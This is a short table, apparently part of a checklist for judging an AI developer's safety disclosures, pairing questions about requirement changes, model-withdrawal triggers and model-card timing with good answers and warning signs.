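| Did a rival's release loosen any requirement? | A clear no, or a public explanation | A new safety policy shortly before launch |
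| What would make the developer withdraw the model? | Specific triggers, a response time and a fallback | A promise to keep monitoring |
| When did the card appear? | On or before launch day | Weeks later |
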